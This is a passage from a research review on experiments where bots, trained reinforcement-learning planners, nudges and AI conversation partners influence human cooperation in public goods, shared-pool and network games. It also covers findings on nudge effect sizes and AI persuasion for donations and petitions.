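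The second study, with 360 new students, did include games without programs. Its programs predicted which members of the other team would return a token and gave to one of those. About 30% of the time, they found nobody suitable and gave to a teammate instead. Favouritism stayed high in games without programs and fell over time in games with them. Teammates no longer gave the programs less than they gave each other, but they still didn't imitate the programs. Favouritism fell mainly because the other team returned gifts.

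The programs therefore influenced the people they gave to, but had little influence as examples. Reserving some generosity for their own side seems to have protected their standing, although the second study also used shorter games, which makes the two hard to compare. Because tokens moved between players without growing in value, neither study shows that the programs made the players better off as a whole.

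### When everyone wants the same result

Groups can also fail when nobody has a reason to defect. In Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, networks of 20 players had five minutes to choose from three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Each player saw only their own neighbours. Everyone earned more the faster the group finished, so nobody gained by holding out.

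Sensible choices could leave the group stuck. A player with a green, an orange and a purple neighbour will match one of them whatever colour they pick. One of the neighbours has to change first, and that neighbour may see nothing wrong. Of 30 groups made up only of people, 20 finished in time, and the median time was 232.4 seconds.

In other groups, programs replaced three of the people. The programs normally picked whichever colour gave the fewest matches, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put them in the best-connected, worst-connected or random positions. Well-connected programs that were random 10% of the time cut the median time to 103.1 seconds, and 17 of 20 groups finished. This worked as well as fixing three players' colours in advance to match a known solution. None of the other eight combinations made a significant difference. One success in nine comparisons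 could be luck, although the benefit was concentrated in networks with few solutions, where groups most need help.

The programs also changed how people played. Programs with no randomness made the people around them more rigid, so clashes that nobody could fix locally lasted longer. Programs that acted randomly 30% of the time made the whole network less stable. Those that did so 10% of the time made well-connected people a little more willing to try a colour that looked wrong, and made people at the edges of the network steadier. The more random the programs were, the less players liked their neighbours, even when the randomness helped them finish. In another test with 340 people, the programs worked about as well when players knew about them.

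This method would do little in a social dilemma. An occasional random choice can break a deadlock that everyone wants to end, but it gives a defector no reason to cooperate.

### When people see only the total

In the networked game, people knew who had defected, but many real groups know only how much they have raised. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one program in each group for ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and shared them equally. Players saw the group's total but not who had given what. The program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round, and the screen described it as either a human or an AI.

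The 236 participants in the analysis began by giving 40 to 50 tokens and ended at 30 to 40. The best predictors of a person's contribution were how much that person had given in the round before and how much the others had given. Neither the label nor the program's strategy made a significant difference. The result for strategy is a problem for an agent meant to raise others' contributions through its own giving. In the first section's example, players matched the others exactly, so one steady giver could stop a decline. The participants here responded to others much more weakly. An extra token of their own in one round was associated with 0.28 more in the next, while the coefficient on the others' contributions was only 0.14.

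The statistical model may understate the program's influence because it controls for the others' previous contributions, which presumably include the program's own. It would therefore miss any effect that worked through the total of those contributions. But the simple averages for the three strategies also largely overlapped.

An experiment can fail to find a significant difference because it is too small to detect one, so Mutzner and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. They chose five tokens, which was 5% of what players had to give. Contributions were 0.40 tokens lower with the AI label, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher. Both ends are within five tokens, so the test supports the conclusion that the label changed average contributions by less than that amount.

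That conclusion depends partly on a five-token limit that the researchers hadn't registered in advance. Their model also allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though the three people in each group see the same total and influence one another. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 79 groups than to 236 independent people, and an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider.

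The test also provides little evidence about how people would treat an AI whose actions they could see. In this game, a person could give less to a machine only by also giving less to two humans.

### When people can single out the AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used a game in which people could treat each member of the group differently. Three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could make a deal without the third. Each group of three played ten rounds together. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were human, and none knew their own label. Any difference in how players treated opponents labelled "Human" and those labelled "AI" therefore came from the labels.

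In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled human. They were included in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, but exclusion explained only 29% of the earnings gap. The rest came from worse terms when they were included, starting with the first offer. Players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label offered about 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The earnings gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted, and it did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

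Telling some participants that the AI players were making decisions on behalf of humans did not clearly narrow the gap, which was 14.8 pence instead of 16, although the data can't quite rule out a small effect. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that people playing a single game cooperated as readily with a human's agent as with a human. People seem to treat agents less favorably when bargaining, so someone who sends an agent to negotiate in a group may get a worse deal because of it, even if the agent bargains exactly as a person would.

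Labels may matter only when individuals are visible. The two experiments fit that explanation, but they also used different games, which could also explain the difference in results. A direct test would repeat the public goods game while showing each player's contribution.

### When others might be using AI

An AI can affect a group without taking part in it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people at the University of Bonn play one round of the four-player pot game from the first section, with 20 tokens each. In two of the three conditions, participants could not use AI themselves. Those who knew that nobody else in their group could use it gave 9.53 tokens on average, while those who knew that some members might use it gave 7.39, or 22% less. (The paper's figure is 29% because it divides the difference by the lower average.) The statistical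 test was one-sided, so the evidence for the drop is modest.

The mix of people looked much the same in both conditions. Free riders made up 12% in one and 13% in the other, and most of the rest were conditional cooperators. But people whose partners might use AI felt less close to them and thought that others considered a smaller contribution appropriate (6.61 tokens instead of 8.64). Conditional cooperators also responded less strongly to what others gave.

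In a second game, each player chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project, and everyone's return depended on the lowest number. If all four put in 20 hours, each earned 32 coins, but if one put in nothing, anyone who put in 20 earned nothing. With AI advice, effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.40, although the researchers had expected it to rise because the advice might help players see that they should all aim high.

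People had good reason to be unsure what an AI would recommend. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. An agent that advises only some members of a group might therefore raise their contributions and lower everyone else's. Giving all members the same advice, and telling them so, might avoid the problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

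### Letting a program play

People may behave differently if they have to let an artificial agent play the whole game for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied a longer version of the flood game that Møller and colleagues used. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. The target was 120 units, and a group that fell short had a 90% chance of losing whatever its members had left.

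In one condition, participants chose one of five programs to play for them. Three each gave a fixed amount every round. A fourth gave only when the others had given enough in the previous round, and a fifth only when the others hadn't given more than their share. In another condition, participants set their program's rules themselves.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| **Six people** | 8 of 12 |
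| **Six programs chosen from a list** | 13 of 15 |
| **Six programs with participants' own rules** | 7 of 8 |
| **Three people and three programs** | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because people who delegate to a program can't lose their nerve or retaliate in anger halfway through. But the samples are tiny, and two more successes among the human groups would have raised their rate from 67% to 83%. Planning ahead may also matter more than programming an agent. The paper describes an earlier study by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly through a machine, but were just as fair without one when they had to state in advance what they would choose in every situation.

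Even a selfish player in a flood game can gain by helping the group reach its target, so the result does not show that delegation overcomes selfishness. Delegation could help people act consistently on their interest in reaching the target. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, though those who had written their own rules were more willing to delegate again.

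The groups that mixed people and programs were the most direct test of whether programs can influence people. The researchers took the programs from groups that had succeeded using participants' own rules, hoping these programs would encourage the humans to cooperate. The mixed groups did about as well as groups of six people. In the five that failed, 80% of the human players thought humans had given more than the programs, but the programs had given very slightly more.

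*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model in which simulated people copy whoever earns more. When the risk of disaster is high, the simulated people give less if the programs already give enough, and more if the programs give too little. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where the paper notes that humans in the mixed groups earned more on average. The programs' contributions may have raised people's earnings instead of the chance of success. In the model, cooperative programs help more when the risk is low, or when they join a group that couldn't have reached the target without them.

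### Small stakes and short acquaintance

In all these experiments, strangers played games that lasted minutes. The networked groups played for about 24 minutes, and the study by Mutzner and colleagues took 17. In that study, giving away a whole round's tokens cost a participant about four pence. The AI label made no difference at those stakes, but it might matter more when contributing costs more.

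The short games also made the programs harder to exploit. The programs that offered to cut ties responded only to each person's last move. A player who understood this could cooperate until they had many cooperative neighbours, then defect whenever the game seemed likely to end. Few players could have worked this out in half an hour without knowing the programs' rules, but people who dealt with such an agent every day might.

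Cutting ties was also unusually easy in the laboratory. Players lost nothing by dropping a stranger with a made-up name, and the stranger couldn't complain or take revenge. People can't drop a neighbour or a colleague so easily, and someone whom everyone has dropped may have nowhere else to go. The programs also had perfect information about who had defected. An agent that had to infer this would sometimes help a group exclude someone who had always cooperated.

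## Experiments in which a trained planner allocates resources or connections

Researchers wrote the rules for the programs that offered people a chance to drop defectors. A computer can also find rules by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. It can start with a planner that treats players more or less at random, let it manage a very large number of games, and keep adjusting it toward whatever raises the players' earnings. People can't play enough games for this. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner on up to 50 million rounds. Their human groups took about 26 minutes to play 15 rounds, so a single group would have needed around 170 years to play that many.

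Researchers therefore let the planner practise on imitations of people. They first record people playing a game under a few simple rules. They then train behavioural clones, usually neural networks, to predict what a player did from what that player saw at each point in the game. After the planner has practised on the clones, the researchers test it on new people who play for money. This test is essential because a planner can succeed in simulation by exploiting quirks of the clones that people don't share. The procedure also works for goals other than welfare. According to the 2025 review *Deep mechanism design*, researchers have used a similar one to train an adversary that undermines people's choices.

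### A pool that players have to refill

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, applied the procedure to a shared resource. Four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 units, each worth 0.8 pence. In every round, the planner offers each player part of the pool, and the player decides how much of it to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units or recover once it is empty.

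new pool = the smaller of 200 and (old pool − units offered + 1.4 × units returned)

If the planner offers the whole pool, the players must return five sevenths of it to keep the pool level. With a full pool, each can keep about 14.3 of 50 units in every round. But players are tempted to keep more, because under equal sharing, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 units to the pool and gets only 0.35 units back in the next round.

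The researchers compared their planner with three fixed rules, all versions of one formula:

offer = *w* × pool/4 + (1 − *w*) × pool × (the player's share of all units returned last round)

The equal rule sets *w* to 1, the proportional rule sets it to 0, and the mixed rule sets it to 0.5. Forty groups played under each rule and another 40 under the planner. Every game could last up to 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this. The table reports inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

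| | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| **Mixed** | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| **Proportional** | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| **Trained planner** | 65% | more than a third | just over 0.2 |

Under equal sharing, players who kept everything still received as much as anyone else, so most groups soon emptied the pool. The mixed rule only partly corrected this. Inequality was low under both rules mainly because nobody earned much.

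Proportional sharing sustained more pools but excluded some players. A player who returned nothing got no further offers, and giving less than the others could eventually have the same result. Suppose three players always return 80% of their offers and the fourth returns 60%. The fourth player's share of the pool falls from 25% to 20%, then 16%, then 12%. After about 15 rounds, the offer is smaller than one unit. Players can return only whole units, so the fourth player can't return anything and is permanently excluded.

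Groups under the trained planner earned about two and a half times as much as groups under the proportional rule, the most productive of the three, and shared the earnings more equally. The planner's only goal was the players' total earnings, so the greater equality was a by-product.

The planner divided the pool fairly evenly when it was large and favoured the players who returned most when it was small. When players kept too much, it stopped making them offers, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous one. Koster and colleagues found that its offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. They conclude that the planner coaxed people into giving. However, part of the same-round relationship arises because players cannot return more than they have received.

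The clones had closely predicted the human results, including how long games lasted and how unequal the games became. The researchers trained them on 537 earlier games, some of which people had played under prototype planners. They then selected four versions that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under a random one, so they did not choose the clones for accurate imitation alone.

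### The rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues next looked for a rule that they could explain to players. They kept the formula for offers but made *w* depend on the size of the pool:

*w* = (pool/200)^22

The researchers chose the exponent 22 because the clones earned the most with it. With an exponent this large, sharing is close to equal only when the pool is almost full. The table shows what happens after a round in which one player returned nothing and the other three returned equal amounts.

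| Pool | *w* | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200** | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| **180** | 0.098 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| **168** | 0.022 | 0.9 | 55.7 |

The penalty for keeping everything is short as long as the others keep giving. Suppose one player keeps all 50 units from a full pool while the others return 80% of theirs. The pool drops to 168, and the player who kept everything is offered only 0.9 units, which is too little to return, so that player has to sit out a round. If the others again return 80%, the pool recovers to 187 and the excluded player is offered about 11. If all four then return 80%, the pool is full again and everyone gets 50.

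In a second experiment, groups under this simple rule earned about as much as groups under the planner, with less inequality. Both did better than groups under the proportional rule. The researchers then trained new clones on 990 games and used them to train a second planner. Groups under the second planner earned more than groups under the simple rule, but with more inequality, in a comparison with 80 groups under each.

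Yet players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Each person rated only the manager they had played with, so the comparison is between different people's ratings. Players under the simple rule were also told how it worked, while those under the planner were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A fuller explanation might have made the planner more popular, but its policy was hard to explain. Either way, people may not approve of an agent that raises their earnings.

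Koster and colleagues also tested whether the second planner would keep working as people got used to it. Another 80 groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Half the groups had the planner. The other half had the proportional rule and an extra explanation that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. The groups with the planner earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. In the flood game, by contrast, the assistant's effect faded after one round. The three-game test did not include the simple rule, so it is unclear whether that rule would have lasted as well.

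### Keeping defectors connected

McKee and colleagues' planner recommended changes to connections instead of allocating resources. Groups of 16 played 15 rounds of the network game from the previous section, in which cooperating costs five cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour ten cents. After each round, the planner suggested links to make or break, and players could refuse. The researchers had trained it with simulated players that were simpler than neural clones. A formula fitted to human choices set each simulated player's probability of cooperating, based on its disposition, how many neighbours it had and how many of them had cooperated.

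The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives. One never changed the network, and one made random recommendations. The third clustered cooperators by first separating them from defectors and then linking them to each other, much as the tie-cutting programs had done. On average, 69.5% of people cooperated in the first round.

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
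|---|---|---|
| **None (fixed network)** | 11 | 42.8% |
| **Random** | 13 | 57.0% |
| **Clustering cooperators** | 11 | 61.2% |
| **Trained planner** | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner recommended nearly every link it could between two cooperators, and it tried to break every link between two defectors. Early in the game it often recommended new links between a cooperator and a defector, but later it increasingly recommended breaking them. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. Most cooperators were in a densely connected centre.

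To find out whether this treatment of defectors explained the planner's success, McKee and colleagues wrote a much simpler planner that imitated it. The simpler planner recommended breaking links between cooperators and defectors 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. It worked as well as the trained planner in 14 new groups. The researchers also used two other planners to test whether dense networks were enough. One matched the density of the trained planner's networks without considering who had cooperated, and the other made as many links as possible. Cooperation fell under both, most steeply in the densest networks.

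Offering everyone links to cooperators had failed in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, probably because the extra neighbours made cooperating more expensive. The trained planner gave defectors cooperative neighbours, but only a few. It also linked cooperators to so many other cooperators that a defector or two made little difference. Adding one defector lowers the share of cooperative neighbours from 100% to 75% for someone who had three neighbours, all cooperators, but only to 91% for someone who had ten.

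Defectors still earned more, and their average payoff never fell below that of cooperators, so punishment doesn't explain why people stopped defecting. For instance, a defector with four cooperative neighbours earns 40 cents a round and would earn only 20 by cooperating. A cooperator with nine neighbours, seven of them cooperative, earns 25. McKee and colleagues suggest that people also cared about fairness or wanted to behave like those around them. Acting on such motives is cheaper in a small neighbourhood, because cooperating costs 20 cents with four neighbours and 45 with nine.

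A selfish player might also have cooperated to get more links. With nine cooperative neighbours, a cooperator earns 45 cents, which is more than the defector in the example earns from four. But the cooperator could then earn 90 cents by defecting on all nine. The results don't separate these motives, so they don't show that the planner changed the behaviour of strictly self-interested people.

The results of the two network experiments seem to conflict on how to treat defectors. Offers to cut ties with them raised cooperation to 79.4% in the earlier experiment, but a similar strategy only slowed its decline in the later one. The length of the games may explain much of the difference. Separating defectors from cooperators removes the advantage of defecting only gradually, and the later game's 15 rounds may have been too few; the earlier game had 30. The earlier groups also contained programs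 that always cooperated. Running both strategies for 30 rounds in otherwise identical groups would help settle the question.

The two approaches ended with nearly the same level of cooperation, so the choice between them may depend on group earnings. Cutting ties reduces those earnings, while the trained planner kept its networks dense and its groups relatively rich. In the pool game, a defector uses up a resource that everyone needs, which may be why the planner there withheld offers completely for a few rounds. Both trained planners let defectors recover, unlike the proportional rule.

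### Whether the planner needs to practise on people

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) trained an earlier planner without human data, in a simulated economy where four artificial workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The planner set a tax rate for each income band and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned to serve their own interests, while the planner learned to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It scored 16% higher on this measure than the best alternative, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

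The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. This reduces their total tax when higher bands have lower rates. Suppose the tax is 60% on the first 50 coins in each period and 30% on anything above that. Someone who earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 60 coins in total, but someone who earns 100 and then nothing pays 45. The planner still outperformed the alternatives, perhaps because it had been learning alongside these workers.

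With human players, a tax schedule from the simulation no longer outperformed the Saez formula on productivity and equality. It did about as well, and did better on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. People sometimes blocked others from resources or trapped them in corners, which the artificial workers had not learned to do. The human players couldn't trade, because the researchers found no trading interface that was easy enough to use, and the lack of trade may have encouraged the blocking.

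In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether human data helps. They used a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player received ten coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. The planner divided the pot with the goal of winning votes. People played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted on which to use in a final, paid game. The clones imitated both how people played and how they voted.

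The table shows three rival rules in a case where the rich player gives five of ten coins and each of the others gives both of their two coins, which makes the pot worth 17.6 coins. The last column shows the share of the vote the planner won against each rule, across all the income levels in the experiment.

| How the rule divides the pot | Rich player gets | Each of the others gets | Vote for the planner |
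|---|---|---|---|
| **Equally** | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| **By coins given** | 8 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| **By fraction of income given** | 2.5 | 5 | 54.5% |

The planner's rule resembled the third rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their income. When incomes were most unequal, voters had no clear preference between the two. The planner also won 63.3% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

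The researchers trained a second planner on simulated players who only maximised their own returns. When incomes were unequal, it paid most of the pot to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. In a vote, 57.2% of people chose the planner trained on clones of human players. The two planners did equally well when everyone had the same income, so human data seems to matter most when players start out unequal.

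Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that seeks votes can also neglect a minority. The minority in this game was the rich player. The others needed that player's money, which gave the player some protection that a poor minority would not have.

Training a good planner requires clones that respond to it as people would, but people can't show how they respond to a planner that doesn't exist yet. *Deep mechanism design* calls this a paradox. One solution is to repeat the cycle of collecting data and retraining. The review describes a project that started with a random rule and, after about seven rounds, produced one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Another solution is to train the planner against players who keep learning. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) let simulated players adapt to each version of the planner, then judged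 that version by how the players behaved as they adapted. Their planners also steered human players toward the intended outcomes.

More recent planners have mostly managed simulated players. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) adds a model that infers each player's hidden traits. The workers in *LLM Economist* (2025) are language models with invented biographies, and another language model sets their taxes. According to the paper, the best tax rate shifts because changing the rate also changes how strongly people respond to tax.

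Qin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extended the pool game to networks in which each player belongs to several overlapping pools. Equal sharing again led to collapse, and proportional sharing produced high inequality. Their trained planner brought cooperation close to 100% in 200-step games on one of the network types it had trained on. In 20,000-step games on some types of newly generated networks, its early gains faded and inequality rose. A simpler rule that the researchers derived from the planner was more reliable and kept working on all the new network types. It protects players with few connections, rewards those with a moderate number for contributing, and shares more equally around those with the most. In Koster and colleagues' experiment, players liked the simple rule because they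 could understand it.

### People who don't behave like the clones

Clones can match people's general behaviour but act at the wrong moments. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Clones trained on 1,700 human games learned the conventions that people share with artificial players. Like people, they sometimes played cards that nobody had given them a hint about, but in different situations.

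Most of the people whom researchers clone have also played for less than an hour, and few will have worked out how to exploit the planner. For example, the simple rule for the pool offers everyone 50 units when the pool is full, whatever they returned before. If three players return 40 units each, the fourth needs to return only 23 to refill the pool. That player can then keep 27 units in every round while the others keep ten. The group's total is as high as it can be, so a planner that maximises only the total cannot do better by intervening.

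McKee and colleagues' planner has a different weakness. It uses only each player's latest choice, so a player could cooperate long enough to collect links and then defect on everyone at once.

Collusion could do more damage. Suppose the fourth player in the pool game once keeps all 50 units while the others return 40 each, and the pool drops to 168. If the other three agree to return exactly 40 each from then on, the pool stays at 168 and the fourth player never gets enough to return anything. The three keep 15.7 units each per round, instead of the 14.3 they would keep if all four sustained a full pool. The group's total falls from 57 to 48. Players in the experiment couldn't talk to one another, so the clones had no examples of such an agreement to imitate.

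*Deep mechanism design* warns that participants who know that researchers will train a planner on their choices may change those choices to get a planner they like better. For example, players who wanted to avoid exclusion could refuse to cooperate after every exclusion, so that a planner trained on clones of these players would learn not to exclude anyone.

Finally, the clones can't leave. Koster and colleagues discarded the roughly 10% of pool games in which someone dropped out, so their clones imitate only people who stayed. In the voting experiment, the rich player could at least stop contributing, which was enough to defeat the planner trained without human data. McKee and colleagues suggest that people might have the option of not dealing with a planner. The most generous players might then leave first, since they would often gain the least by staying.

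## Trials of nudges and machine persuasion

A planner needs control over something that people want, such as a share of a pool or a link to another player. An agent without that control can still change how people see a choice, or talk to them about it. Researchers have tested both methods on millions of people, but few of those people faced a true social dilemma. The trials therefore give clearer evidence about whether individuals change their choices than about whether groups end up better off.

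### Whom a nudge can reach

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Suppose the four-player pot from the first section came with a form already filled in at 20 tokens. A strictly self-interested player gains 12 tokens by changing the 20 to zero, so that player will keep the default only if changing the form is more trouble than 12 tokens are worth. A conditional cooperator has less reason to change it and, if all the players know they have the same form, some reason to expect the others to give.

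A reminder helps someone who meant to cooperate and forgot, but it gives a free rider no new reason to contribute. Fixed messages are also easy to ignore, and the one in the flood experiment made no difference.

A report of what others do changes expectations, so it should affect conditional cooperators most, and it can raise or lower what they give. If the reported average is 15 tokens, exact matchers will give 15, whether they had planned to give 10 or 20. A free rider in the pot game can ignore the report, but in the flood game even a selfish player should respond to it, for instance by giving nothing after learning that the others have already reached the target.

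The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. It doesn't seem to depend on whether the person decides quickly or carefully, or on whether the person is told about the nudge. An agent could therefore disclose its nudges without making them much less effective, but they probably wouldn't persuade people who would rather not cooperate.

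### How large the effects are

In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications, as Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) recounts. They reported an average effect, written *d*, of 0.43 standard deviations. If contributions to the pot had a standard deviation of seven tokens, an effect of that size would raise the average contribution by about three tokens.

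Such an average can be badly wrong if journals prefer positive results. Suppose a nudge does nothing and many teams test it on 44 people each. A few will find a statistically significant positive effect by chance. If journals print only those results, the average published effect will be about 0.7. With 4,400 people in each trial, it would be only 0.07.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Some of their models estimated how much more likely certain results were to be published, and others used the tendency of less precise studies to report larger effects. They then combined the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. They ran this analysis once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study.

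| Average effect (*d*) | Before correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All nudges** | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| **Information, such as what others do** | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Structure, such as defaults** | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| **Assistance, such as reminders** | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Prosocial behaviour** | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| **Environmental behaviour** | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

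The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates its results. For nudges that provide information, the data fit an average effect of zero at least ten times better than a nonzero average. For all nudges combined, the data fit both possibilities about equally well in one analysis and favoured a nonzero average by about three to one in the other. The evidence on defaults and similar changes is also inconclusive. Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects vary within nearly every category, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

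Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were more concerned about how much the effects varied. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08, a range that includes both great successes and serious backfires. Some of that spread may come from publication bias. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object to such averages altogether, because the averages combine results that have no common meaning and include studies that don't properly test a nudge.

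Government trials offer a way around selective publication, since a researcher can count the failures too. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for public agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap, or five points, to selective publication made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges.

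The rise of 1.4 percentage points was a relative increase of 8%, which implies that about 17.5% of people would have acted without a nudge. From that baseline, the rise is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.04. Maier and colleagues reached the same figure using a different method, though the match may be partly luck because the nudges weren't the same. An effect this small can still be worthwhile for an agent that sends messages almost for free, since messaging 100,000 people would get another 1,400 to act.

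Later syntheses differ on whether the average effect is slightly above zero or indistinguishable from it. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, covering financial incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a range of 0.044 to 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges alone, in which the corrected average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the 14 were of poor quality, and the synthesis found no reliable way to tell which nudges work.

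### When other people get the benefit

Energy use comes closer to a social dilemma, because a household that cuts back bears the inconvenience while everyone shares the climate benefit. The household also saves on its bill, so its motives are mixed. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* puts the effect of comparing households with their peers at 0.077 and the effect of information at 0.048. Both estimates draw on the largest trials in the collection, so the effects are probably real but too small for an ordinary study to detect. Commitments and appeals to the climate had effects of about 0.25, but mostly among people who had volunteered, who presumably need less persuading.

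*Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors*, a broader review of 430 studies, reports an average effect of 0.31 before correction for publication bias. The average effect for environmental nudges in the table was even higher before correction, but close to zero after it. Eating less meat mostly benefits animals and the climate. For attempts to encourage it, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* finds a corrected average effect of 0.01.

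Defaults look more promising. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 across 14 estimates, though the plausible range is 0.17 to 1.00. In *Small on average* (2026), Busch reports on a meta-analysis of 110 studies of food choices and food waste, in which changes to defaults and availability consistently worked better than information campaigns and labels. But the food results may not carry over to people who can free-ride on a common pot, because they have more to gain by undoing a default than most diners do.

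A small effect could also grow or fade as people respond to one another. Suppose a nudge gets three exact matchers to start at 11 tokens instead of ten, alongside one free rider. They each give 7.3 tokens in the next round instead of 6.7, then 4.9 instead of 4.4, so the gain shrinks along with their contributions. With four matchers and no free rider, the extra token would last as long as they played. A trial that measures one person's choice once can't show which of these would happen.

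### Talking people into giving

A language model can answer objections, unlike a fixed message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared one with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to present concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

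The experiment had 2,888 participants, including a comparison group who chatted about something unrelated. Compared with that group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave were more generous. Some of each increase may have come just from raising the subject, but that can't explain the 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers.

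Giving to charity is in one respect a harder test than the public goods game, because donors get nothing back, whereas a player who puts a token in the pot gets 0.4 of it back. But a strictly self-interested person would have kept the whole pound after any conversation, so the people the AI persuaded must have had at least some concern for others. The money was also a small windfall, and the canvassers had to type, which is presumably not how they usually raise money.

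The AI had secured a larger gift at first, but when Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

### Changed minds and changed behaviour

Most research on machine persuasion measures opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. People talked with an AI about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign it, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, support for the petition's cause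 rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

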